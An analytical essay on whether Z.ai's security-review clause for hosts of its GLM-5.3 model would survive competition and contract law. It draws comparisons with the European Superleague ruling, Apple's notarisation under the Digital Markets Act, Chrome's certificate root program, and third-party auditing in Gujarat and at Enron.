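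FIFA and UEFA govern world and European football, and they also organise competitions and sell the broadcasting rights. Their rules required their approval for any new club competition and let them punish clubs and players who took part in an unapproved one. Twelve leading clubs announced a Super League in April 2021, and the company behind it challenged those rules. In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the court accepted that a sport may need a system of prior approval. But it held that a dominant organiser abuses its position if it runs such a system without substantive criteria and detailed procedures that make its decisions transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate.

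The court applied this both to power that a government grants and to power that an organisation acquires through its own conduct. That removes a defence Z.ai might otherwise have, because its control over hosts comes from a licence it wrote. The court also warned against demanding more of a newcomer than of the organiser's own competitions, or setting identical conditions that a newcomer can't realistically meet.

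On the same day, the court ruled against the International Skating Union, which had threatened skaters with severe bans for entering unapproved races. Under the union's rules, disputes went to sports arbitrators in Switzerland. The court found this inadequate because no court able to apply EU competition law could properly review the arbitrators' decisions. Appeals therefore need to go to a body that can examine the competition problem.

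The table applies these requirements to GLM-5.3, on the assumption that Z.ai is dominant.

| Requirement | What Z.ai would have to do | What the clause provides |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Publish criteria and procedures before a host applies | Neither |
| Objective | Judge hosts on evidence about security | Z.ai "reasonably" determines scope and method |
| Non-discriminatory | Hold its own hosting service to the same standard | No such duty |
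| Proportionate | Match its demands and restrictions to the risk | A ban on all commercial use until the host passes |
| Open to effective review | Accept a court's power to examine a refusal | No appeal procedure, and no court named |

Z.ai could correct much of this without lowering its standards, by publishing a few pages of criteria and promising to apply them to itself. The European court did not decide that FIFA and UEFA had to approve the Super League, and a host that won a similar case might get a fair review and still fail it.

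### Apple's checks under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act deals more directly with security. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated, so the Commission doesn't have to prove dominance in each case. Under Article 6(4), Apple, as a gatekeeper, must let iPhone users install apps and app stores from other companies. Apple may still take measures to stop this software from endangering the integrity of the phone or its operating system, but only if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and Apple justifies them. According to the preamble, Apple must also show that no less restrictive measure would protect the device.

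Apple requires every such app to pass notarisation. Automated scans look for malware and other faults, and Apple's staff check things like whether the app works as its developer describes. Apple therefore inspects products that compete with its own App Store, much as Z.ai would inspect hosts.

The check could extend well beyond malware. In July 2024, Apple twice rejected a rival app store from the games company Epic because its "Install" button and a label looked too similar to those in the App Store. Apple approved the store after Epic complained publicly, but told Epic to change the design in a later version. It is hard to describe delaying a competitor's launch over this as strictly necessary, because similar buttons pose little threat to an operating system, although Apple had an argument that they might confuse users.

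The Commission has focused on the conditions around Apple's check. In June 2024 it opened an investigation into Apple's terms for other ways of distributing apps, and said it was examining the checks separately. In April 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Apple was breaking Article 6(4) through a new fee, overly strict conditions for developers and a confusing installation process. None of these objections concerned notarisation itself. On the same day the Commission fined Apple €500 million under another article for preventing developers from freely directing customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store. Apple changed its fees in June and challenged the fine in court in July.

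A related decision in March 2025 concerned developers who want their products to work with iPhone features. The Commission required Apple to give them better technical information, keep them informed about their requests and follow a more predictable timetable, but the GLM-5.3 clause contains no similar requirements.

Z.ai is not a gatekeeper, and the law's list of platform services does not include AI models as a separate category. The list does include cloud computing, and in November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Some of the companies the GLM-5.3 clause covers are therefore more likely than Z.ai to come under these rules.

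If the test did apply, Z.ai would have to explain why a review of Amazon was strictly necessary when Featherless could sell the same model without one. It would also have to show why it couldn't rely on Amazon's existing security certificate. The exception in Article 6(4) protects the gatekeeper's own device and operating system. AWS runs GLM-5.3 on its own computers, so poor security at AWS would not endanger Z.ai's computers. Z.ai would need a different legal basis to address concerns about criminals misusing the model.

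### Z.ai's market power

ASME's code had the force of law in most states, FIFA and UEFA control access to professional football, and nobody can put an app on an iPhone without using Apple's system. But a cloud company that can't sell GLM-5.3 can sell other models instead. Brand and Lambert, who criticise such licences, observe that there are many good alternatives, both open and closed.

Z.ai's own test results support them. Few customers would notice the differences between GLM-5.3 and its rivals in these results. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 lists 88.2 for its model, 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 87.9 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Both of those rivals beat GLM-5.3 on Toolathlon, a test of using software tools. On GDPval-AA, which covers professional work, GLM-5.3 leads with 1,769 points, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max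 has 1,739.

A lawyer for a refused host would look for a narrower market, perhaps open-weight models for security research. Customers in that market want to run a model on computers they control and may not want to apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks on ExploitGym under the shorter time limit, while Kimi K3 completed 36 and Qwen3.8-Max completed 14. The gap is still large even with noze's caution that Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's speed.

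Competition authorities often define a market by asking whether a single seller of all the products in it could profitably raise prices by 5 or 10 per cent. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would switch to other products, the market has been defined too narrowly. Even if security research counted as a market under this test, Z.ai would have trouble exploiting its lead, because customers could switch to smaller hosts of the same model.

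The refused host could also argue that access to GLM-5.3 is a market of its own. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the US Supreme Court allowed a similar argument about spare parts for Kodak's copiers. Kodak faced strong competition when it sold copiers, but customers who already owned one needed Kodak parts and might have paid much more for them before replacing the machine. AI customers are usually less tied to one supplier. A company that changes models may have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests, which could take weeks for a complicated system, but it doesn't have to discard expensive equipment.

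Dominance is also hard to establish when products become outdated so quickly. The European Court of Justice generally presumes that a company with at least half of a market is dominant, and China's Anti-Monopoly Law contains a similar presumption. But Z.ai could lead a narrow market in August and lose that lead in October. A court would want evidence that its power lasted, perhaps across several models, and there is little sign of that yet. That could change if GLM models became the standard choice for some important kind of work and cloud customers refused substitutes.

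### The freedom to refuse a licence

Hydrolevel made its own device, and the Super League's clubs had their own players. They needed the reviewer's permission to compete, but they weren't asking for its product. AWS, by contrast, wants to sell a model that Z.ai paid to train. The analogy is weakest here, because a company can normally choose whom to supply.

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), which concerned a telephone company's duty to share its network, the US Supreme Court explained why courts should generally not force successful companies to help their rivals. Both sides might invest less, judges would have to set prices and other terms, which they do badly, and negotiations between competitors could lead to collusion. American courts make a few exceptions, for instance when a monopolist ends a profitable arrangement with a rival for no apparent reason except to harm it. Z.ai's move from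 the MIT licence slightly resembles this, but AWS can keep selling the older GLM models on the old terms.

European law is somewhat more favourable to the refused company. Under *IMS Health* (2004), a dominant company may have to license its intellectual property if others can't do without it and the refusal blocks a new product that customers want, would eliminate all competition in a neighbouring market, and has no objective justification. A large cloud company would not meet most of these conditions, because it has other models to sell and many hosts already offer GLM-5.3.

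A more recent case gives the host a better argument. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. In *Alphabet v. AGCM* (2025), the European court held that the app's maker did not have to prove Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had designed it for other companies' apps. Z.ai likewise published GLM-5.3 for others to use. But the host would still have to prove that Z.ai was dominant, and the court allowed Google to justify a refusal by showing that the app would endanger the platform's security. A developer that applied good criteria consistently could probably defend itself on similar grounds.

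Z.ai could therefore have refused to license any large cloud company, or kept its weights private, with little risk under competition law. Inviting these companies to take a security review could expose it to more scrutiny, because a company that promises a review has given up some of its freedom to refuse for other reasons. How much it has given up is mainly a question of contract.

### What "reasonably" adds

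A host can challenge the review under contract law without proving market power. Under the clause, Z.ai must determine the review's scope and method "reasonably", a word that noze's summary of the licence leaves out. The review would look almost entirely discretionary without that word, which lets a host ask a court to compare Z.ai's choices with what a sensible developer might have done. But the licence names no governing law, and legal systems differ in how closely they examine such choices.

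English law limits a party's discretion under a contract even where the contract states no limits. In *Braganza v. BP Shipping* (2015), an engineer disappeared from a ship, and his employer denied his widow a death benefit because it believed he had killed himself. The contract left that judgment to the employer. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow because such a serious conclusion needed stronger evidence than the employer had. A party with this kind of discretion must use it in good faith, consider the relevant facts and avoid an irrational result. An express duty to act reasonably is normally stricter, because the court can apply its own view of what is reasonable.

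For comparison, many English leases let a tenant transfer the lease only with the landlord's consent, which the landlord may not unreasonably withhold. In *International Drilling Fluids v. Louisville Investments* (1986), the Court of Appeal explained that a landlord can't refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with the lease. But the landlord doesn't have to be right, as long as a reasonable person could have reached the same conclusion. By the same reasoning, Z.ai could insist on testing how a host detects hackers even if some experts thought the test unnecessary. It would have a much harder time defending a demand for the host's price plans, or for a share of revenue before the review could start.

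The comparison is less helpful for the verdict, because "reasonably" expressly applies only to scope and method. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, may help to fill the gap. It covers contracts in which one party's duty depends on its being satisfied with the other's performance. If a court can practicably apply an objective test, the preferred test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. Expert witnesses can assess security, so a host could argue that a reasonable reviewer would have passed it.

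A host whose review is delayed could invoke Article 159 of China's Civil Code, which treats a condition as met if a party improperly prevents it from being met for its own benefit. Suppose a host sent Z.ai a complete application and Z.ai ignored it for six months while signing up the host's customers. The host could claim that it should count as having passed. A court might respond that passing a security review is not the kind of condition the article covers, or that Z.ai was just short of staff. If the wording of the terms was unclear, Article 498 would help the host, because it resolves doubts about standard terms against the party that supplied them.

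None of these arguments gives a host a quick answer. If it starts selling GLM-5.3 because it considers Z.ai's demands unreasonable, it risks a claim for breach of the licence and perhaps for copyright infringement. If it waits for a judgment, Z.ai will probably have released several newer models by then. The host can improve its position before any dispute by sending Z.ai its existing certificates, asking for written criteria and proposing a date for the decision. If Z.ai doesn't reply, or asks for a share of the revenue, a judge will have specific conduct to assess as well as the word "reasonably".

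## Browser makers and certificate authorities

Companies that issue security certificates for websites also depend on a competitor's approval. Google decides whether its Chrome browser will accept their certificates, and it issues certificates itself. Disputes over these decisions rarely go to court. Google and the other browser makers have a review process with published rules, outside audits and public discussion. Z.ai could copy much of it.

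### What a certificate authority does

When someone types a bank's address into a browser, the browser has to confirm that the computer that answers belongs to the bank. The bank's site proves this with a certificate, a small file that links the site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority issues the file after checking that the applicant controls the name, and adds a digital signature that is practically impossible to forge. The browser checks the signature against its root store, a built-in list of the authorities it trusts. If the authority isn't on the list, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the site.

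Customers pay for certificates so that browsers don't show their visitors a security warning, and a certificate from an authority that a major browser rejects is worth little to them. Rowley and Trzupek, in slides for the certificate authority DigiCert, put Chrome's market share at about 65 per cent in 2024. If Chrome rejected an online shop's certificate, about two in three visitors would see the warning, even if every other browser accepted the certificate.

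Google Trust Services, Google's own certificate authority, has operated Google's root certificates since December 2016. It supplies Google's sites and gives other website owners free certificates, so Google gains less from a rival authority's removal than a company that sells certificates would. Apple and Microsoft also make browsers and run certificate authorities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, doesn't run one, but it helped found Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority.

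### Rules, audits and public reports

Browser makers and certificate authorities write a common set of rules, the Baseline Requirements, in an association called the CA/Browser Forum. A new rule needs the votes of two thirds of the participating authorities and more than half of the browser makers. No single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to these rules, according to the policy of the Chrome Root Program (2026), the Google team that manages Chrome's list of trusted certificate authorities.

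A browser maker can add rules stricter than those of the CA/Browser Forum. In 2019 Google proposed that the forum cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months. Every browser maker that voted was in favour, but only about a third of the authorities were, so the proposal failed. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would enforce the shorter limit anyway, and the other browser makers followed. In 2025 the forum approved an Apple proposal to reduce the limit to 47 days by 2029, and no authority voted against it. Some authorities may have concluded they would have to comply whatever the result.

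Google consults certificate authorities about its rules, but it decides which comments to accept. It sent them a draft in November 2024 and received 98 comments from 19 of them, the Chrome Root Program (2025) reported. Google revised the text and held a second round, which brought 21 more comments and further changes. It also adjusted an earlier plan to limit how long a root certificate can stay on the list, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together*.

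An outside auditor must examine each authority at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods covered, and a new applicant needs one complete audit before it applies. Authorities must also report their own mistakes, however minor they seem, on Bugzilla, a public website run by Mozilla where anyone can question them. An authority that misses a deadline for fixing a problem must file a second report about the delay. When an authority applies to join a browser's list, the public announcement now links to its full incident history, according to a 2026 presentation at the CA/Browser Forum.

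These rules are far more detailed than the GLM-5.3 clause, but they are similarly weak on timing. Chrome's policy doesn't promise applicants a decision by a particular date. If Google updates the policy while an application is at the review stage, the applicant must check that it meets the new version and resubmit.

### DigiNotar's clean audits

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. An intruder got into its outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers two weeks later and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that the intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers and issued at least 531 false certificates. Nobody could establish the full number because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which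 DigiNotar kept on the same servers.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and hired security specialists, but didn't tell the public. One of the certificates it missed was for google.com. Somebody used it for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and roughly 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. The attack came to light in late August, when an Iranian user posted about a warning in Chrome. The browser had detected the false certificate because it had a built-in record of the keys Google's sites used.

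DigiNotar's defences were weak. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists missing antivirus software, weak administrator passwords and insufficient logging. Yet an independent auditor had checked the company every year against the European standard for certificate authorities. DigiNotar had received its latest audit certificate on 1 November 2010, less than eight months before the break-in.

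Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked on Mozilla's public mailing list whether Mozilla would keep accepting audits from PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had earlier reported that DigiNotar maintained effective controls over its keys and certificates. Mozilla had not decided. Another participant pointed out that the auditor might have done poor work, DigiNotar might have hidden something, or the standard might have allowed a company with serious weaknesses to pass. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and Mozilla couldn't tell which was right from a short public statement that the audit had gone well. Lucas Adamski proposed suspending an auditor for six months the first time a company it had passed was compromised, for a year the second time and for life after the third. That would give auditors a reason to look harder, but it would also punish a careful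 auditor whose client was breached by an exceptionally skilled attacker.

Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. ENISA doubted that browser makers could have done the same to Comodo, which had suffered a similar attack in March and had about a quarter of the market. Removing it would have broken too many websites.

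Browser makers now depend less on audits because of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Chrome expects every new certificate to carry proof that a log has received it, so Google, its competitors and website owners can look for false certificates. The logs make it much harder to use a false certificate for weeks without anyone noticing, though they can't reveal weak passwords.

### The removal of Entrust

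Entrust had been a public certificate authority for more than twenty years when its dispute with the browser makers began in 2024. Mozilla judged the original mistakes relatively minor. In one earlier case, 395 certificates gave "NA" as the state or province of a large organisation. The Baseline Requirements allow five days to revoke certificates with such mistakes. Entrust let customers keep faulty certificates for longer, and in one case deliberately went on issuing them.

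An authority that can't replace certificates in five days over a mistake that endangers hardly anyone, such as a wrong province, probably couldn't do it after a break-in either. Entrust had also promised in 2020 to revoke certificates on time. Mozilla asked for a public report by 7 June 2024, and readers criticised the report in detail. One objected that the improvement plan marked an item "complete" when Entrust had only created a board and hadn't explained what the board would decide. Others complained that Entrust charged customers extra for the automation that would have made quick replacement possible.

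Google announced its decision on 27 June, after Entrust had submitted a revised report. In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, Dickson (2024) gave the Chrome team's nine grounds, including wilful rule violations, late and incomplete reports, and broken commitments. He supported them with 36 references to specific incidents and messages. Entrust could therefore dispute the evidence point by point, but its chief executive mostly accepted it. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) admitted that Entrust had misread the requirements and granted extensions that the rules didn't allow, but said the company would stay in the business.

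Under the final timetable in Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November, about four and a half months after the announcement. It would accept older ones until they expired. Website owners had time to find another supplier, and companies could override the decision on their own computers.

Mozilla reached its own decision on 31 July. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, found Entrust's new promises no better than the ones it had broken, and set a cut-off of 30 November. Apple chose 15 November, according to DigiCert. Mozilla's agreement is good evidence that Google had not invented a reason to remove a competitor. The evidence is imperfect because Mozilla already knew Google's decision and got most of its income from making Google the default search engine in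 Firefox.

Entrust first arranged to check applicants on behalf of another authority, SSL.com. On 29 January 2025, seven months after Google's announcement, Entrust (2025) sold its public certificate business to Sectigo. Sectigo (2025) said the purchase doubled its enterprise business. Google probably gained few of these customers, because Entrust specialised in certificates that identify the organisation behind a website, while Google Trust Services mainly checks that an applicant controls the site's name. But Entrust's removal strengthened Sectigo, which ENISA had described in 2011, when it was called Comodo, as perhaps too large to fail.

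### Removals in 2025 and 2026

Google's next announcement was less informative. On 30 May 2025, Google gave two months' notice that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) refers to compliance failures and unmet commitments, in nearly the same words as the Entrust announcement. The notice on the public forum, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), does not list the grounds for the decision, unlike Dickson's. Readers could search Bugzilla for the two companies' incidents but would have to guess which ones had persuaded Google. Some of the affected certificates carried the name of Taiwan's cabinet, so a foreign government also had to change its arrangements in two months.

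Google scheduled three of DigiCert's root certificates for removal from Chrome's list on 1 July 2026 because it wants roots on the list to serve only websites, and not also electronic signatures or software. The removals did not depend on any misconduct. DigiCert's customers could switch to its other roots.

The same rule ended the Spanish company Firmaprofesional's independent business in website certificates. Google wrote on 10 July about six of the company's intermediate certificates, according to its public incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026). Firmaprofesional found a seventh, and Google set a cut-off of 30 September. None of the seven had ever issued a website certificate. But the rule can't have surprised Firmaprofesional, which had ignored two consultations on the policy and twice confirmed that it intended to comply. It didn't ask for an exemption, and by the end of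 August it was issuing all its public website certificates through DigiCert. Google had also misdescribed two of its certificates, and accepted the company's correction.

Keeping different uses apart improves security because a change that websites need can't then break somebody's electronic signature. The separation also costs a small authority proportionately more than a large one. Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs fits this kind of rule better than an individual refusal does, since the rule applies to everyone and has a respectable purpose. There is no sign that Google adopted it to weaken competitors, but an authority that suspected this would struggle to prove it.

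### Google's treatment of its own authority

Chrome's rules do constrain Google Trust Services in some ways. From September 2027 each authority may have only two roots on Chrome's list, and Google Trust Services' statement of its practices lists five. It must also report its failures publicly. *Google Trust Services* (agwa-bugs, 2021), written by an outsider, lists the authority's repeated failures to answer questions about incidents on time. Google Trust Services blamed its reliance on a few people who could speak for the company. Critics replied that it had promised in 2019 to fix its communication.

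In June 2026, certificate authorities had to state in their policy documents that they followed Chrome's rules. Let's Encrypt missed the deadline. Its report, aaron (2026), in *Let's Encrypt*, mentions that Google Trust Services had filed a similar one. If Google Trust Services had been secretly coordinating with the Chrome team, it would probably have met the deadline.

Influence can also take subtler forms. The person who filed one of DigiCert's incident reports recalled being surprised when the Chrome team said it preferred an authority's statement of its practices to do little more than restate the Baseline Requirements. Google Trust Services and Amazon had written such statements shortly before. This is one person's recollection, and the Chrome team may have had good reasons for its view. But engineers who share an employer may also share ideas about good practice, and a competitor that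 works differently then has to adapt.

None of these incidents was as serious as Entrust's, so nobody knows whether Google would remove its own certificate authority from Chrome for similar failures. Mozilla could remove it from Firefox, but Firefox users would get warnings on Google's sites, and many would switch to Chrome.

### Article 45 and public authority

The European Union has challenged the browser makers' right to make these decisions alone. Since July 2016, under a regulation called eIDAS, national authorities have supervised companies that issue "qualified" website certificates, which confirm the legal identity of the organisation behind a site. Originally, browsers didn't have to accept these certificates or display that identity. Article 45 of the revised regulation, which took effect in May 2024, obliges browser makers to do both and forbids mandatory requirements for these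 certificates beyond those in EU law.

Supporters argued that a few private companies, mostly American, should not decide which European businesses can identify themselves online. A supervisory authority acts under a law that elected politicians passed, and a company can challenge its decisions in court. Supporters also wanted users to see who owned a website. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox had moved verified company names out of the address bar, because research suggested that few people noticed them. The decision may have been right, but it reduced the value of a product that certificate authorities sold, and they could do nothing about it.

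Several hundred security researchers objected to the draft law in an open letter in November 2023. A browser normally lets any authority on its list vouch for any website, so a certificate from an authority in one country could help intercept a citizen's email in another. Under the draft, each of the 27 EU governments could have put an authority on every browser's list, and browser makers could not have removed it without official permission. The researchers also feared that the ban on extra requirements would stop browser makers from requiring Certificate Transparency.

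Earlier cases gave browser makers reason to worry. In 2013 Google discovered false certificates for its own sites that traced back to France's national cybersecurity agency. The agency blamed human error in a system for inspecting traffic on a government network. The Dutch state had supervised DigiNotar as an issuer of qualified certificates for electronic signatures. After DigiNotar was breached, Mozilla at first kept trusting the certificates the company had issued for the Dutch government, because the government had assured it that they were safe. The government withdrew that assurance a few days later. The assurance may have been given honestly, but the government had a stake in the matter because its own websites depended on those certificates remaining trusted.

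The final law gives browser makers more freedom than the researchers had feared. According to its preamble, the duty to recognise qualified certificates doesn't affect browser makers' freedom to choose how they secure and encrypt web traffic. Under Article 45a they may also take precautions against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. They must explain these concerns in writing to the Commission, the supervisory authority and the companies affected. If the authority investigates and doesn't withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

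This would probably cover another DigiNotar, but it is less clear that it would cover another Entrust, whose failures were mostly late revocations and broken promises. It would be hard to use against a company like Firmaprofesional, whose certificates only had the wrong structure. European standards allow a site to use two certificates, which could avoid much of the conflict. An ordinary certificate, under the browser maker's rules, secures the connection, and a separate qualified certificate identifies the site's owner. A government could then decide whose identity a browser displays without gaining any power to intercept traffic.

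### Google's remaining discretion

The table shows who does the five jobs in a review under each system.

| Job | Chrome's list | EU qualified certificates | GLM-5.3 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria | The CA/Browser Forum, with additions by Google | EU lawmakers and standards bodies | Z.ai |
| Examine the company | Outside auditors, Google and the public | Outside auditors and the national authority | Z.ai |
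| Decide | Google | The national authority | Z.ai |
| Hear appeals | Nobody within the process | National courts | Nobody named in the clause |
| Check the reviewer | The public and other browser makers, who can't overrule it | The European Commission and courts | Nobody named in the clause |

Google is accountable mainly because the evidence is public. Outsiders could read Entrust's reports before Google decided and judge whether the decision followed from them. Audits add less than their cost suggests, as DigiNotar showed, but they let an authority prove its security without opening its premises to a competitor. The other browser makers also review the same evidence. If Google had removed a well-run authority that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft all kept, it would have been pressed to explain why. Z.ai could publish its criteria and reasons at any time, but no second reviewer has a say over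 GLM-5.3.

Google can still ignore all of this. It adds and removes root certificates "at its sole discretion", according to the Chrome Root Program's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025), and keeps only those whose value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk, though it has no formula for weighing the two. Some agreements between other companies also need Google's approval. In August 2026 it told the Japanese authority SECOM (2026) that it had needed permission before issuing a certificate that extended Chrome's trust to another company's authorities. An authority that disagrees can complain publicly or sue, perhaps under the competition rules on approving rivals, but Chrome will keep rejecting its certificates in the meantime.

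Google could still act quickly in an emergency if certificate authorities had a right of appeal. Chrome could block an authority immediately, and an outside panel could then examine whether the evidence was accurate and whether Google Trust Services had been held to the same rule. If Google had acted wrongly, the panel could order it to restore the authority. In slower cases such as Entrust's, the panel could rule during the notice period, before the authority lost customers over a decision that might be overturned.

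## Who pays and who inspects auditors: Gujarat's factories and US accounting

Certificate authorities choose and pay their own auditors, as most audited companies do. An auditor who fails a client may lose next year's fee, and a reputation for strictness may drive other clients away. If hosts hired auditors to take over Z.ai's review, the reviewer would depend on the host instead of competing with it. Researchers in India have tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditors. The United States mostly let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors, but created an organisation to inspect those auditors.

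### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat, a state in western India, took the state government to court for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The High Court then ordered yearly audits. Each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reports.

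Low prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants paid an average of 24,000. Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. A plant that only wanted a good result had no reason to pay for laboratory tests.

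The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment, starting in 2009, with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees an audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

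Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. For particles in the air, auditors reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Auditors were apparently inventing numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings within the limits and the back-checks found 56 per cent, so roughly 29 per cent of readings were false passes.

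The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Under it, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks, so some auditors evidently still cheated. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from attracting more honest firms.

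About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could easily be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28 per cent fall for air and water together, which doesn't show that the fall was nearly all in water.

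The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from honest reports, made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator seldom closed a plant that was slightly over a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the time. Accurate audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

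### Separating the reforms

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, so they introduced the reforms as a package. As a result, they can't tell how much random assignment would have achieved without back-checks, or whether either reform would have worked at the old price.

The bonuses began a year after the other reforms, which provides some evidence of their separate effect. Auditors under the new system already reported more pollution in the first year, so the other reforms had an effect without bonuses. When the bonuses started at the beginning of 2010, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no similar jump at the other plants. The timing suggests that the bonuses contributed, but something else could have changed then.

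The evidence on back-checks is weaker. After the colleges made surprise visits to plants under the old system, the auditors of those plants reported more accurately under that system, perhaps because they now expected more visits. Higher pay probably did little by itself. Audit firms working under both systems could have spent the extra money on better measurements everywhere, but their reports improved mainly where the new rules applied. Once their work was being checked, though, auditors may have taken more care to avoid losing well-paid work.

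The reforms also depend on one another. If nobody rechecks the readings, a randomly chosen auditor can still take a bribe or skip the tests. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If the fee is lower than the cost of the tests, even an honest auditor can't afford to do them. Adopting only the cheapest reform could easily produce much less than the 80 per cent improvement.

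The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that auditors do better work when the companies they examine don't choose and pay them. He pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. But he accepted that the study helped reformers inside the regulator overcome resistance. It also measured the size of the problem, which nobody could have worked out from the general principle.

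The method needs some adjustment for more complicated audits. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning a financial auditor to a client for more than a year, because learning the client's books takes time. The same would apply to someone examining a cloud company's network.

### What Gujarat adopted

The regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. The High Court had created the audits, so it also had to consent, which it didn't do until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Industry pays for the audits again, but at a fixed price.

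The regulator did not adopt the back-checks. In 2019 its officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements, according to 3ie. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects the reason was a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 audit report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, describes serious problems in 26 plants' pollution audits from 2017 to 2019, after random assignment had begun. Only six calculated total air pollution, and five of those got it wrong. Some readings didn't match the regulator's own inspections or the plants' automatic monitors. The public couldn't see any of the audits. CAG concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated". Many of these plants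 were power stations, refineries and other sites larger than those in the experiment. CAG also did not compare the audits with older ones, so the reforms may have improved auditing even if the system was still poor.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's model but changed nothing. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that they don't address conflicts of interest over payment. The rules also allow a company to commission its own audit, but don't specify how that fits with random assignment. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, which protects the public if the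 auditor has been bribed but also lets a bribed official overrule an honest auditor.

In March 2026 the ministry put the National Productivity Council, another government body, in charge of certifying and monitoring the auditors for five years. The council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* says application forms "will be available soon".

### Enron, Andersen and the PCAOB

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding much of its debt. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it was strict. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing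 public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then Andersen had hardly any business left.

Until then, accounting firms had mainly reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report, which came out a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. No large firm had ever failed such a review. The reviewers were competitors with the necessary expertise, but each knew that another large firm would soon review its work, which gave it a reason to be lenient. Regular mutual tests might give OpenAI and Anthropic the same reason.

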